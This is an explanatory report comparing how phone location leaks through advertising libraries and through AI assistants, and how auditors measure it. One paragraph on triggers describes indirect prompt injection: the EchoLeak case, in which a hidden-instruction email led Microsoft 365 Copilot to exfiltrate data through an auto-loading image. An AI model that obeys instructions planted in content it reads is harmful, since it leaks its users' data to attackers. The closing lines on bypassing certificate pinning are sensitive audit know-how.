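# Measuring what AI assistants collect from phones, with methods built to catch location tracking by ad libraries

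## How location leaves a phone through an ad library and through an AI assistant

A smartphone works out its position from satellite signals, Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and its operating system passes that position to apps that have the user's permission. Some apps then send it to other companies, commonly through an ad library, which is third-party advertising code that a developer builds into an app to earn money. The industry calls such a package a software development kit, or SDK. To catch ad libraries sending out users' locations, privacy researchers check what an app may access, record the traffic it sends, and repeat the same test with the phone actually or apparently in different cities.

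AI assistants can now hold the same permissions, and they come in three main kinds. A chatbot app, such as ChatGPT, is an ordinary app that the user installs. A system assistant, such as Siri or Gemini on Android, is part of the operating system. A screen-operating agent reads the screen, usually as screenshots, and taps and types in other apps for the user. When a user asks any of them for a nearby pharmacy, some version of the user's location normally has to leave the phone. This location data takes a different path from an ad library's, and a method designed for ad libraries can miss much of it.

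### What a location permission grants

Android and iOS run every app in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the app cannot reach sensitive data on its own. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes how an app must request access through a prompt that the operating system displays and controls. For location, the user's answer determines how precisely the app can locate the phone, and when.

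Google's *Request location permissions*, a guide for Android developers, distinguishes two levels of accuracy. An approximate location is accurate to within about 3 square kilometres. A precise location is usually accurate to within 50 metres and sometimes to within a few metres, which is enough to identify a street or a building. If the user chooses approximate, the app gets an approximate location even if it requested a precise one. Apple gives iPhone users a Precise Location switch for each app. With the switch off, the app gets a location accurate only to within miles, which shows roughly which city the phone is in, according to the trade site 9to5Mac.

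Android's approximate location used to be a 2-kilometre-wide square in a fixed grid. According to Google's March 2026 announcement *Redefining location privacy*, such a square might contain only a handful of users in a thinly populated area, so Android 17 uses a larger area where fewer people live. When a test is repeated in several places on Android 17, the same "approximate" setting can therefore produce a coarser position in a small town than in a city centre, even before any app handles the location.

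Android separates foreground from background location access. Access counts as foreground while the app is on the screen or is running a foreground service, a task that shows a permanent notification. Such a service lets the app keep reading the position after the user presses the Home button or turns off the display. Any other access counts as background access, which a family-tracking app might need. Background readings are as precise as foreground ones. Since Android 10, developers have had to declare background access separately; on older versions it came automatically with foreground access.

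One-time access is narrower still. The iPhone prompt offers it as Allow Once, alongside Allow While Using App and Don't Allow. Android 17 adds a location button that developers can place inside an app. When the user taps it, the app gets a precise position for that session only. *Minimum Scope*, a policy page for Google's Play app store, requires the button in apps that target Android 17 and need a precise position only for a moment. Its first example is a search for nearby shops, cash machines or restaurants. Google expected to begin enforcing the rule in late October 2026.

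Refusing all of these permissions still leaves some location information exposed. Each internet connection carries an IP address, the number that tells servers where to send their replies, and a server can estimate a rough area from it. Many photos also contain the coordinates of where the user took them. Radway and colleagues built a research app that looked for such photos and treated the most frequent location among them as the user's probable home. Permission to read photos lets an app like this read past locations too.

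### Why an ad library gets whatever its host app got

Android has no separate location permission for libraries. Google's *SDK Runtime overview* explains that Android, like most operating systems, runs an SDK inside its host app's sandbox, where it inherits the app's permissions and can reach the app's memory and storage. If a user lets a weather app read the phone's location for a local forecast, an ad library inside the app can call the same location function and receive the same coordinates. No second prompt appears, because Android treats the library as part of the app, which already has permission.

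The developer may not know this is happening. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, reported in August 2026 that several ad libraries collect location by default whenever the host app has location permission, so a developer who never changes the settings still shares users' locations.

Google designed a way to stop libraries from inheriting an app's permissions. Its SDK Runtime, which arrived with Android 14, was meant to run participating libraries in a separate process with a short list of permissions. The proposed list covered internet access, basic information about the network and the phone, the advertising identifier and a set of privacy-preserving advertising functions, but not location. Google later announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) that it would retire SDK Runtime and a number of related projects, giving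 low adoption as one reason.

The remaining limits on Android are mostly policy. Google's Play rules forbid developers to request location solely for advertising or analytics, and they ban all sale of device location data. The first rule does little to stop ad libraries from inheriting an app's location access. A weather app has a good reason to request location, so it complies with the rule, and its ad library gets the same access. The new location button should help more because it shortens the time in which a library can read a precise position. During that time, though, the library presumably has the same access as the app.

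An advertising or analytics library in a chatbot app inherits the app's permissions, just as it would in a weather app or any other. An auditor of a chatbot therefore has two possible leaks to look for, one through the assistant and one through third-party code in the same app.

### One ad request, from coordinates to auction

In *Characterizing Location-based Mobile Tracking in Mobile Ad Networks*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2019) describe four parties to a typical mobile ad sale: the publisher, who owns the app and serves ads to its users; the sell-side platform, which sells the app's ad space; the demand-side platform, which buys space for its clients; and the advertiser, who wants to show an ad. The ad library is the sell side's software on the phone. According to Hu and colleagues, it collects data because the more information the sell side can offer about the user, the higher the bids.

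As the weather app loads a screen with an empty banner at the bottom, the ad library requests the phone's position from the operating system. The operating system checks the app's permission and returns a latitude, a longitude and an estimate of their accuracy. The library sends these to its company's server, along with the phone's advertising identifier, a code that the operating system assigns so that companies can recognise the device.

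The ad company now assembles a bid request, a structured message that describes the ad slot and the person about to see it. Most of the industry uses a common format, which *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (Butler, 2016) defines for the IAB Technology Laboratory, an advertising standards body. Later versions keep the same location fields. One part of the message describes the app. Another gives the device's model, operating system, mobile carrier, IP address and advertising identifier, along with a location record that has fields for latitude, longitude, country, city and postcode. A second location record, attached to the user, can hold the person's home base, as distinct from where the phone is now. Many of these fields are optional, so two exchanges can follow the standard exactly and still send very different amounts of location data.

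An exchange, the marketplace that runs the auction, sends the bid request to potential buyers. Their software reads it and decides whether to bid and how much. The highest bidder's ad appears in the banner. This process, called real-time bidding, happens in the fraction of a second the ad takes to load. Estimates of how many parties receive the data vary. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write that potentially dozens of bidders receive it at once, while EFF writes of thousands of potential advertisers. Neither gives a count for a typical auction, and the number surely differs between exchanges.

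Every company that receives the bid request can read it, including those that lose the auction. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that Mobilewalla, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data), bid in such auctions and kept the data it received even when it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. According to the complaint, a bid request gave Mobilewalla the advertising identifier, the time, the name of the app, the make of the phone and, where location sharing was on, precise coordinates. The complaint also says Mobilewalla itself estimated that about 60 percent of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from exchanges. To collect data this way, a company only has to take part in the auction and save the bid requests it receives.

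Some exchanges send much less. Google tells bidders in *Geographical Targeting* that its exchange takes device locations only from IP addresses, not GPS. The exchange also widens the area until enough users share it, and shortens the IP address before passing it on. A latitude and longitude in a bid request therefore don't prove that anyone read the phone's GPS.

### How fine a coordinate is

Latitude and longitude are angles, and each decimal place corresponds to a distance on the ground. The Earth measures about 40,000 kilometres around through the poles, so one degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, and each further decimal place divides that distance by ten. Two decimals give steps of about 1.1 kilometres, three about 111 metres, four about 11 metres and six about 11 centimetres. For longitude, the steps shrink towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, so the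 third decimal corresponds to about 111 metres at the equator, 84 metres in New York and 56 metres in Oslo.

These figures describe the precision of the written coordinate, which can be much finer than the accuracy of the phone's reading. A phone that shares only an approximate location can still report it with six or more decimals, because software tends to print every digit it has, even though the true position may be anywhere in an area of 3 square kilometres. The standard bid request allows for this with separate fields for the estimated accuracy in metres, the source of the location (such as the phone's own location services or its IP address) and the age of the reading in seconds. A coordinate with an accuracy of 5 metres and an age of 3,600 seconds shows where the phone was an hour ago, to within about 5 metres. Butler also warns against sending the midpoint of a postcode area as if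 it were a device's position, since it looks just like a real reading. Google's exchange does send the midpoints of cities, but it gives their accuracy as the radius of a circle with the same area as the city.

Removing decimals from a coordinate limits its precision, but what remains can still be surprisingly precise. The Media Grid, an ad exchange, describes in *Geo Object* how it anonymises the coordinates of people who have opted out under European or Californian privacy law. The wording is ambiguous, but the exchange appears to keep three decimals. If the original reading was good, a coordinate rounded to three decimals lies no more than about 56 metres north or south of the phone. That narrows the position to part of a block in a city, and may narrow it to one house in the countryside.

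A tester checking whether an app sent a precise location should therefore measure the distance between the coordinates it sent and the phone's real or simulated location, rather than count the digits in the coordinates. One close match could be luck, if the app sent only the midpoint of a larger area and the phone happened to be near it. Close matches at several different places are much less likely to be coincidental.

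### "Find a pharmacy near me"

An assistant can start from the same coordinates, but it uses them to answer a question. Its central component is a language model, which receives a prompt and generates a reply. The prompt contains everything the model is given for that reply: the user's words, the maker's instructions, earlier messages, and any documents or images added by the software. The model can also produce a request for a tool, such as a map search. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. When a user asks for something "near me", the data sent from the phone and its recipients depend on the kind of assistant.

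A chatbot app sends the user's message to its maker's server. If the user has allowed location access, the app can attach coordinates. If not, the server can estimate location from the IP address, or the model can prompt the user for a postcode. Many users will type a street name into their question, which sends a precise location off the phone as part of the message, without any location permission.

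Coordinates are awkward input for a language model, so a server may convert them first. For example, the research app by Radway and colleagues bundles the phone's current position with the other data the user has agreed to share and uploads it over an encrypted connection. A program on the server then converts the coordinates into a readable address before the data goes to the language model. Someone watching the phone's traffic would see the coordinates but not the address used in the prompt.

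The model next generates a search request, perhaps for pharmacies within a kilometre of that address. The maker's server may run the search on its own index or send it to a mapping company, in which case the request goes from one server to another without passing through the phone. This is an example of onward sharing, meaning whatever a company does with data after the data has reached its servers. The phone gets back a list of pharmacies, possibly with a map or links that it loads from somewhere else. Those downloads are sometimes the only outward sign that another company took part.

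The maker of a **system assistant** usually also makes the operating system, so the app permissions above cover only some of the ways location can reach the company. Android 17 shows an on-screen indicator when an app reads the location, but not if the app is part of the system. According to Apple's *Location Services & Privacy*, iPhone system features send the phone's location to Apple to make suggestions and search results more relevant, and a setting lets the user withhold the precise position.

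A system assistant can also draw on much more than location. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the version of Siri that Apple presented in June 2026, ahead of its public release. A layer that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects a searchable index of the user's content, whatever is on the screen, and tools that carry out actions inside apps. In Apple's demonstration, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a football match. Siri fetched the match schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages, wrote an invitation with a menu and prepared it to send to a group chat. A request for a pharmacy could similarly bring in a message about a prescription, and the data would then reveal something about the user's health as well as a place.

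Some of the assistant's processing happens on the phone and produces no network traffic. For requests too complex for the phone, Apple uses servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, which it says keep no user data and can be inspected by outside researchers. Scientific American cites press reports that the largest model behind the new Siri derives from Google's Gemini and that some of the processing might run in Google's data centres. If so, describing the recipient as "Apple's servers" would be an oversimplification. Wherever the processing runs, a phone without a stored map will normally have to send some indication of its location to get a list of nearby pharmacies.

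A **screen-operating agent** can learn where the user is without holding a location permission. The agent captures the screen and sends the image to a model, usually on a server. The model returns an action, such as a tap or some text to type. The agent carries out the action, then captures the screen again and repeats the process. To find a pharmacy, it might open the phone's map app, tap the search box, type "pharmacy" and read the results. The map app reads the phone's position under its own permission and shows it as a dot on the map. The next screenshot contains the dot, the street names around it and possibly a "Home" label.

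Two streams of data then leave the phone. The map app sends coordinates to the map company, as it would for any user, and the agent sends pictures of the map to the company behind the model. Checking the agent's permissions would reveal access to the screen but perhaps not to location. Searching its traffic for the phone's latitude would find nothing, because the position is sent as part of an image rather than as text. The pictures also include whatever else was on the screen, such as any message notification that arrived while the agent was working.

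### Who receives the data, and what can be seen from the phone

Researchers usually sort the recipients of phone traffic by ownership. The first party is the service itself. A platform party is another domain of the same owner, as when Gemini on Android contacts a Google mapping domain. A third party is a different company. For a weather app with an ad library, this sorting largely separates tracking from normal use, because coordinates sent to an advertising company go to a third party and aren't needed for the forecast. It is much less useful for an assistant, because the most revealing transfer, the full prompt, often goes to the first party.

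The table compares the two kinds of data flow as a matter of design. How particular products behave is a question for measurement.

| | Ad library | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient** | An advertising company, then bidders and sometimes data brokers | Often the assistant's own maker, sometimes with other companies behind it |
| **Payload** | Mostly labelled fields such as latitude, longitude and advertising identifier | Free text, audio, photos or screenshots, sometimes with coordinates attached |
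| **Trigger** | Fixed code that runs when an ad slot loads | The user's request, then the model's choice of data and tools |
| **Repeatability** | Fairly high: the same version under the same conditions tends to send the same fields | Lower: the same words can lead to different tool calls, and the maker can change the model without updating the app |
| **Memory across sessions** | An advertising identifier links one request to the next, even across apps | Account history and saved memories can supply a location with no new reading |
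| **Legitimate need for the data** | None for the app's own function; location raises the price of the ad | Often real, at least for an approximate location |
| **Visibility from the device** | The transfer to the ad company; the auction runs on servers | The transfer to the maker; many tool calls run on servers, and work done on the phone leaves no traffic |

The last row looks similar for both because a tester who records everything the phone sends sees only the first transfer, not the ad auction or the chatbot's map search that follows. But the first transfer to an ad library already shows a third party receiving the user's location, while the first transfer to an assistant may show only that a company received a question its own user had sent it. If the assistant's maker then passes the location to an advertiser, the phone's traffic may look the same.

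The row on triggers also covers indirect prompt injection, which has no real counterpart in advertising code. An assistant reads emails and web pages that strangers have written, and this text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions, so the model can end up following instructions from a web page. Scientific American gives the example of EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The attacker sends one email with hidden instructions. Later, when the recipient asks Copilot about something unrelated, Copilot follows those instructions and sends data out through an image that loads automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Because of such attacks, an assistant's behaviour in a laboratory test with an empty inbox may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a phone full of other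 people's messages.

An assistant's memory can also complicate these tests. Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that she lives near a certain station, and on Friday asks for a pharmacy near her. The model can answer from Monday's conversation without the app reading her phone's location. A tester who looked only at Friday's session would then correctly conclude that the app had sent no coordinates, even though the answer depended on where she lives. In a test across several cities, an assistant that remembers the previous city may give an answer for the wrong one, and the tester could wrongly conclude that location doesn't affect its answers.

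Legitimate need is the hardest row to apply. Over-collection means sending data that the user's request did not require. This is easy to judge for an ad library, since the banner would load without any location, but for an assistant it depends on the question. Google tells developers that an approximate location is enough to show the three closest branches of a shop within ten miles, and that a precise one helps with walking directions. Yet the same page lists searches for nearby shops among the ordinary uses of the button that grants a precise location. Both positions are reasonable, because the precision needed also depends on the place. An approximate area of 3 square kilometres is enough to find the only pharmacy in a small town, but not to tell which one is nearest in a city centre with a pharmacy on every other corner. A tester therefore has to decide before the test how much precision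 each request needs in each place.

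## Permission audits and published disclosures

A permission audit checks what an app may access and what its developer discloses. Most of the material is public: the app package, the label in the app store, the privacy policy, and the documentation that ad companies write for developers. Researchers don't have to run the apps, so they can audit millions of them.

### Reading an app without running it

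An Android app's package contains its code and a manifest, which lists every permission the app can request. An auditor looking for location tracking checks the manifest for approximate, precise and background location. An app can't obtain a permission that is missing from its manifest, but the user may have refused one that is listed. Nguyen, Di Tullio and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAssist*, avoid this problem by reading the permissions that an app holds on a user's phone.

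The auditor then looks for ad libraries. Their code usually contains recognisable names, and Exodus Privacy, a French non-profit, checks apps against a list of these names. A match means the library is in the package, but the library may never run, or the developer may have turned off its location setting.

Data-flow analysis goes further by following the phone's position through the code, from the function that returns it to the point where the app displays, stores or sends it. If the path ends in an ad library's request to its own server, the auditor has found a way for location to leave the phone.

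*Detecting and Measuring Aggressive Location Harvesting in Mobile Apps* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents LocationScope, a tool that works out how precise a position each app requests and how often, then traces where the position goes. It groups these paths by apparent purpose, such as local weather, and flags apps that collect far more than others in their group. It compares apps with each other because there is no agreed standard for how much location data each service needs. Among 2.16 million free Android apps from 2021, LocationScope flagged 14,091. On apps that the researchers had labelled by hand, 97 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers also found 41 apps that filled in the user's postcode and read the precise location more than three times a second on average, when a single approximate reading would have been enough.

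LocationScope would be hard to apply to an assistant. Filling in a postcode is a single purpose, so an auditor can compare apps that do it. In a chatbot app, the same code may send coordinates for a question about pharmacies, a weather forecast or a walking route. The coordinates go to the maker's server in each case, and an auditor can't tell from the code what the user asked.

### Store labels

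Apple and Google require developers to publish a summary of the data their apps collect. According to Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, developers fill in the app's privacy label themselves and must include the practices of any third-party code in the app. A developer who doesn't know what an ad library collects can therefore publish a false label without knowing it. Google's equivalent, the Data safety section of its Play store, also relies on developers' declarations. Nguyen and colleagues write that Google does not verify them.

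Apps' privacy labels also change over time. The *Privacy Label Observatory Wiki* from GWUSEC, a research group at George Washington University, describes an archive of labels from more than 1.6 million iPhone apps. The group now updates the archive monthly. An auditor could use it to check whether a developer revised an app's label after adding an assistant.

Comparisons of labels with permissions need careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 16 percent of 2,347 Android apps had labels fully consistent with their permissions. Their system flags an app if it holds a permission for data that the developer hasn't declared. It found, for example, that the Facebook app could access the call log but didn't declare it. The system also flags declared data that no permission covers, such as the financial and health data that Facebook declares. But no Android permission controls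 what people type into an app, so a developer who declares such data may just be thorough. A chatbot with an accurate label would almost always fail this test, because its users type in personal information such as symptoms and home addresses.

### EFF's investigation of ad libraries

EFF examined documentation, code and traffic in its August 2026 investigation. It reviewed the public developer documentation of dozens of widely used Android ad libraries and singled out four that collect location by default. It asked the companies behind all four libraries and the developers of the apps it named for comment, and reported replies from two of the companies.

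| Ad library | Reach claimed by the company | Location in the documentation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| InMobi | Over 2 billion users | Sent automatically when available; developers can opt out, but InMobi recommends sharing and advises them to request precise location | None reported |
| BidMachine | Over 600 million users | Collected automatically once the app has permission; no instructions for opting out | Corrected its documentation but kept the default |
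| Verve's HyBid | Over 1.5 billion users in more than 10,000 apps | On by default | Explained how it coarsens the data |
| Huawei's Petal Ads | More than 85,000 apps | Included in ad requests by default; the opt-out appears in the last section of a separate compliance guide | None reported |

InMobi tells developers in its documentation that ad slots with location data typically earn more, and Huawei opens its integration guide by recommending location permissions to raise revenue. Huawei also promises to use precise location only to work out an approximate one, but its guide doesn't define "precise" or "approximate".

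According to one page of BidMachine's documentation, the library could track a device's location automatically, but another page, written to help developers complete Google's Data safety section, described precise location as "not collected". EFF used Exodus Privacy to find apps containing the library, ran two of them on a test phone and recorded their traffic. Both apps, QR Scanner and GPS Speedometer, sent precise coordinates to a BidMachine domain. Neither showed a notice or asked for consent first, and neither one's Data safety section listed location among the data the app might share with third parties. People have downloaded QR Scanner more than 50 million times and GPS Speedometer more than 10 million.

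BidMachine corrected the page within days of EFF's inquiry. It replied that it could not get a location unless the user had granted the app permission, and that publishers were responsible for their apps' permission and consent flows. Android does work this way, but a developer who relied on the old page would have told users that the library did not collect precise location.

Verve replied that HyBid reads a stored position derived from networks, not GPS, and coarsens it to a radius of at least 1,850 feet, or about 560 metres. HyBid's code is open, so EFF could check this. The code uses only network-derived positions and rounds latitude and longitude to two decimals. Rounding can move a point by up to about 556 metres north or south, which matches Verve's figure. The rounded coordinate narrows the phone's position to about 1.2 square kilometres at the equator, 0.9 in New York and 0.6 in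 Oslo. These areas are smaller than the 3 square kilometres of Android's approximate location, but much larger than a building.

EFF chose these four libraries because they have this default, so its investigation doesn't show how common the default is. The evidence for BidMachine comes from traffic, for Verve from code, and for InMobi and Huawei only from the companies' own documentation.

### Labels and permissions of AI apps

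Most published comparisons of AI apps come from Surfshark, a company that sells virtual private networks. It counts how many of the 35 data types on Apple's privacy label each developer declares. 9to5Mac's *AI chatbot privacy ratings for the most popular iPhone apps* describes a comparison of ten chatbots. iGeeksBlog's *Meta AI collects the most personal data among iPhone chatbots* reports an average of 14 types. Meta AI declared the most, at 33, followed by Google's Gemini at 23, including precise location. Seven of the ten apps declared some kind of location data, which Marketing-Interactive's *AI chatbots are getting 'aggressively' data hungry* reports as a rise from 40 to 70 percent in a year. With so few apps, a change in which chatbots are most popular could account for part of the rise.

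These counts are based on what companies declare, so a company that declares everything it might collect will look worse than one that leaves things out. This may affect Meta's ranking. In a later Surfshark comparison of 171 apps from five companies, reported in TechRadar's *Meta's apps hoover up triple the data of Apple and Microsoft*, Meta AI again had 33 data types, while Facebook, Messenger, Meta Ads Manager and three other Meta apps had 32 each. An assistant and an advertising dashboard do very different things, so Meta probably declares nearly the same list for all these apps. Meta AI's label on Apple's App Store is also tentative, listing data that "may be collected" and linked to the user's identity.

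Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison*, reports Surfshark's count of 31 data types in the privacy disclosures for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. The count is best treated as a starting point, because only the individual entries on the label could show whether the 31 types include precise location.

Even a complete label for the Muse app might cover little of what the agent can access. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent and the user's data are on a dedicated virtual machine, and people can also talk to the agent through WhatsApp. Before the launch, Android Authority reported that Muse might connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and health apps. A user who connects a calendar, which may contain the address of every appointment, presumably gives the agent access to an online account without granting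 any new permission on the phone.

An agent that operates the screen of an Android phone needs rights other than location permissions. One is the right to run an accessibility service, a feature designed for people who have difficulty using a touchscreen, which can read the text and buttons in other apps and press those buttons. The developer must declare the service in the manifest, and the user must switch it on in the phone's settings. An agent that records the screen as video needs the user's consent through a system prompt, which has appeared for every recording session since Android 14. An audit for location tracking therefore has to check for both of these rights as well as location permissions.

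Agents built into browsers are even harder to audit from labels, because a browser's label covers the whole browser. An auditor can't easily separate what the agent collects from what the browser collected before the agent was added. Surfshark (2025) compared five browsers with built-in agents by reading their privacy policies and store disclosures.

Privacy policies can fill some of these gaps if they name the companies that receive data. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of 20 chatbot websites with the sites' recorded traffic. Eight policies described recipients or purposes only in general terms. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that received conversation text. Claude and OpenRouter listed many of the third parties on their sites and the types of data those companies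 received.

### Custom GPTs and their Actions

Researchers have audited custom GPTs in much more detail. These are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions and can connect to outside services through Actions. For each Action, the developer writes a specification that lists and describes the data fields the service accepts. The model uses the specification to pick out matching details from the conversation and send them to the service. The request leaves from OpenAI's side, so a recording of the phone's traffic would not capture it. Anyone who can download the specification can still see which data fields the service accepts.

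Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024. They used a language model to sort the field descriptions into 145 data types, and human reviewers judged about 92 percent of a sample correct. Half of the Actions collected five or more data items. Among GPTs with Actions, 13.4 percent requested some form of location, but only 2.3 percent requested GPS coordinates and 0.7 percent an exact address. Most of the others presumably requested something coarser, such as a city. OpenAI forbids requests for passwords, API keys and other credentials, but 9.1 percent of GPTs with Actions made them.

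Some of the Actions were advertising services. When the researchers tried Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggests recipes, its recipe Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising Action called Adzedek received the whole query, including details about the user's health. All the Actions in a GPT share the same context, the text that the model reads, much as an ad library shares its host app's permissions.

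Wu and colleagues then checked each data type against the Action's privacy policy, again with a language model. They counted a disclosure as consistent if the policy mentioned the data type, whether clearly or vaguely. Only 5.8 percent of Actions had consistent disclosures for everything they collected. The abstract describes these Actions as clearly disclosing their practices, which is too generous because one of them had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones. But the test is also strict, because an Action fails if its policy omits a single data type. For nearly half of the Actions, the policy covered more than half of the data types.

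The checking tool also tended to flag disclosed data as undisclosed. On a hand-checked sample of 625 data items, it caught almost 99 percent of the undisclosed ones, but about 13 percent of the items it flagged had been disclosed. Combined with its overall accuracy of 87 percent, these rates imply roughly 70 wrong flags among some 150 disclosed items. The true share of fully consistent Actions is therefore probably higher than 5.8 percent, though the sample is too small to estimate it well.

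Many of the policies had little to check. Wu and colleagues found that, among those that appeared at least four times in the collection, 27 percent were empty and 3.8 percent were one-pixel images of the kind companies use for tracking. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found a working policy link for 92 of 109 outside services. One of the broken links was a placeholder the developer had never replaced.

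Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, examined 5,286 GPTs with Actions, most of them from data collected by April 2024. They graded each GPT's disclosure as complete, partial or broken, a scale that *SkillVet* (2021) had applied to apps for Amazon's Alexa. A complete disclosure names every type of personal data the GPT sends. A partial one names some of them or uses general terms, and a broken one is missing, can't be accessed or mentions none of them. About 15 percent of the GPTs had complete disclosures, 43 percent partial and 38 percent broken; the rest had policies that the software couldn't process.

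The 15 percent looks better than Wu and colleagues' 5.8 percent mainly because a GPT that sends no personal data automatically counts as having complete disclosure. Of the 792 GPTs with complete disclosure, 753 sent no personal data and only 39 sent any. None of the 181 GPTs that requested a geographic location had complete disclosure; 105 had partial disclosure and 76 had broken disclosure.

Carrillo and colleagues also ran a small live test to see what the fields would contain. They set up three services, connected each to a GPT and recorded what arrived. The first, a weather service, received the location exactly as the user had typed it. ChatGPT did not add coordinates or an estimate from the user's IP address, and if the user gave no location, the field was empty or absent. The second had a field for the user's original text, with an instruction to mask names and other sensitive details,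 but it received the full prompt unmasked. The third, for writing CVs, had fields for many kinds of personal data, and the model filled in as many as it could from the prompt. In these tests, how much data ChatGPT sent depended on what the developer had asked for and what the user had typed.

### From a right to its use

The live test provided information that no audit of documents can. A specification with a location field shows that the service can receive a location. Whether the service receives "Paris" or a street address depends on the user's message and on what the model extracts from it.

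Phone permissions also don't show why an app sends data. Suppose two chatbot apps both have permission to read precise location. One attaches coordinates to every message, and the other sends them only when the user asks for something nearby. Their manifests and privacy labels could be identical. Static analysis might find the condition that separates them, but not if the app waits for an instruction from the server. To identify over-collection, an auditor has to observe the app while it runs and match each transfer to the request it served.

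Screenshots are the hardest case. The code may show that an agent captures and uploads images of the screen, but not whether an image contains an empty search box or a map centered on the user's home. A privacy label can cover both under a broad heading such as "user content."

Even the list of recipients can be incomplete. Wu and colleagues found two Actions, from Zapier and JustPaid, that could load other Actions while running, and Zapier advertised access to thousands of them. An auditor reading the specification would see Zapier's name but not the services reached through it.

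### Finer permissions for agents

Some researchers want to redesign permissions so that each decision covers a particular piece of data and the purpose of sharing it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that current permissions suit agents badly. Asking for permission at installation works only if the developer knows what data the app will need, but an agent often works this out during a task. Asking each time would interrupt the user so often that the agent would save little effort, and people who see too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

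Their alternative is a permission assistant that learns a user's preferences and answers on the user's behalf. To test whether these preferences are predictable, they showed 205 participants scenarios and asked which data an agent should share. Participants' choices depended on the context but were fairly consistent within a given context, and often resembled other people's. The researchers then built a predictor that combines a language model, which is given examples of the user's earlier decisions, with a method that draws on the choices of similar users. It predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9 percent with no history for a user and rose substantially with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

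Although 85 percent accuracy is impressive for a prediction, it is low for a safeguard. If errors were independent, an agent making five decisions for one task would get all five right less than half the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the system decided only the cases it was most confident about, leaving the rest to the user.

The proposal also assumes that the agent and its maker are trustworthy and that the danger comes from outside tools, such as a travel-booking service that asks for a passport number for a domestic flight. A permission assistant of this kind could stop the booking service from receiving the number, but it would not limit what the phone sends to the agent's maker.

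Carrillo and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, which is to show users the exact data before it is sent and let them edit it. Someone looking for a pharmacy could then replace a street address with a district name. This would bring back some of the interruptions that automated permissions are meant to avoid, but it would let users judge the actual data, which labels and manifests don't contain.

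## Multi-city traffic experiments on ad networks

In controlled traffic capture, researchers run an app under fixed conditions and record its traffic to find out what it sends. In 2019 Hu and colleagues repeated such captures with phones that appeared to be in ten US cities to test ad networks, the companies behind ad libraries. They showed that most of the networks received precise coordinates. Their figures are much less clear on whether ad networks track people more in large cities.

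### A short history of traffic analysis

Early tools for catching leaks followed data inside the phone. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, marks private data when an app reads it and follows the mark while the app runs. This tracking is easy to break, though. *Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis* (Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2017) explains that such tools can lose track of data if an app saves it to a file and sends it later.

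Other researchers analyzed the traffic itself. The tool ReCon learns what requests containing personal data look like, so it can guess that the value after the label "deviceid" is a device identifier. Most of this work was on Android, but *MobileAppScrutinator* (2016) introduced the first platform for detecting leaks from iPhone apps as they ran.

Continella and colleagues built Agrigento, a tool that runs an app several times to learn what its traffic normally looks like, changes a private detail such as the phone's location, and runs the app again. If the traffic then differs in a way that chance can't explain, the app has probably sent that detail, perhaps in a disguised form. Among 750 apps, Agrigento flagged 278, compared with 155 for ReCon and 72 for a tool based on TaintDroid. Some of the gap came from differences in how the researchers had used the apps. When ReCon analysed the same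 recordings as Agrigento, it flagged 229. The researchers checked the 49 apps that only Agrigento had flagged, and they confirmed leaks in 32, counted 5 as false alarms and could not settle the other 12.

The first comparisons of tracking between places were done on the web. *Variations in Tracking in Relation to Geographic Location* (Fruchter, Miao and colleagues, 2015) recorded visits to popular websites from several countries and found significant differences in tracking. *Tracking Location Privacy Leakage of Mobile Ad Networks at Scale* (Hu, Yan and Zheng, 2018) measured location leaks through mobile ads and proposed a way to blur location data before ad networks receive it. The 2019 study focused on differences between cities.

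### Reading encrypted traffic

Apps encrypt most of their traffic with the TLS protocol, so someone who records the traffic can usually see which server the phone contacted but not what the phone sent.

An intercepting proxy solves this by taking the server's place. When an app opens a connection, it checks the server's certificate, a signed file that confirms the server's identity. The proxy sends its own certificate, which it generates on the spot and signs with the tester's key. Because the tester has already set the phone to trust that key, the app accepts the certificate and encrypts its data for the proxy. The proxy decrypts the data, records it and forwards it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

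Certificate pinning blocks this method. An app that uses pinning accepts only certificates that its developer chose in advance, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even if the phone trusts it. This protects users from forged certificates, but it also stops auditors from reading the app's traffic. Pradeep, Paracha and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Certificate Pinning in Android & iOS*, found that 6.7 percent of popular Android apps and 11.4 percent of popular iPhone apps pinned connections while running. Most of the pinned destinations belonged to third parties, which is a problem for research on ad libraries. The pinned connections that the researchers managed to decrypt did not contain significantly more personal data than other connections, except for advertising identifiers on iPhones.

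*mopri* (2026) describes several ways around pinning. A tester can rewrite the app to remove the check or, without changing the app's code, intercept the function that performs it. The tester can also copy the data from the phone's encryption software before encryption, which makes the proxy unnecessary.

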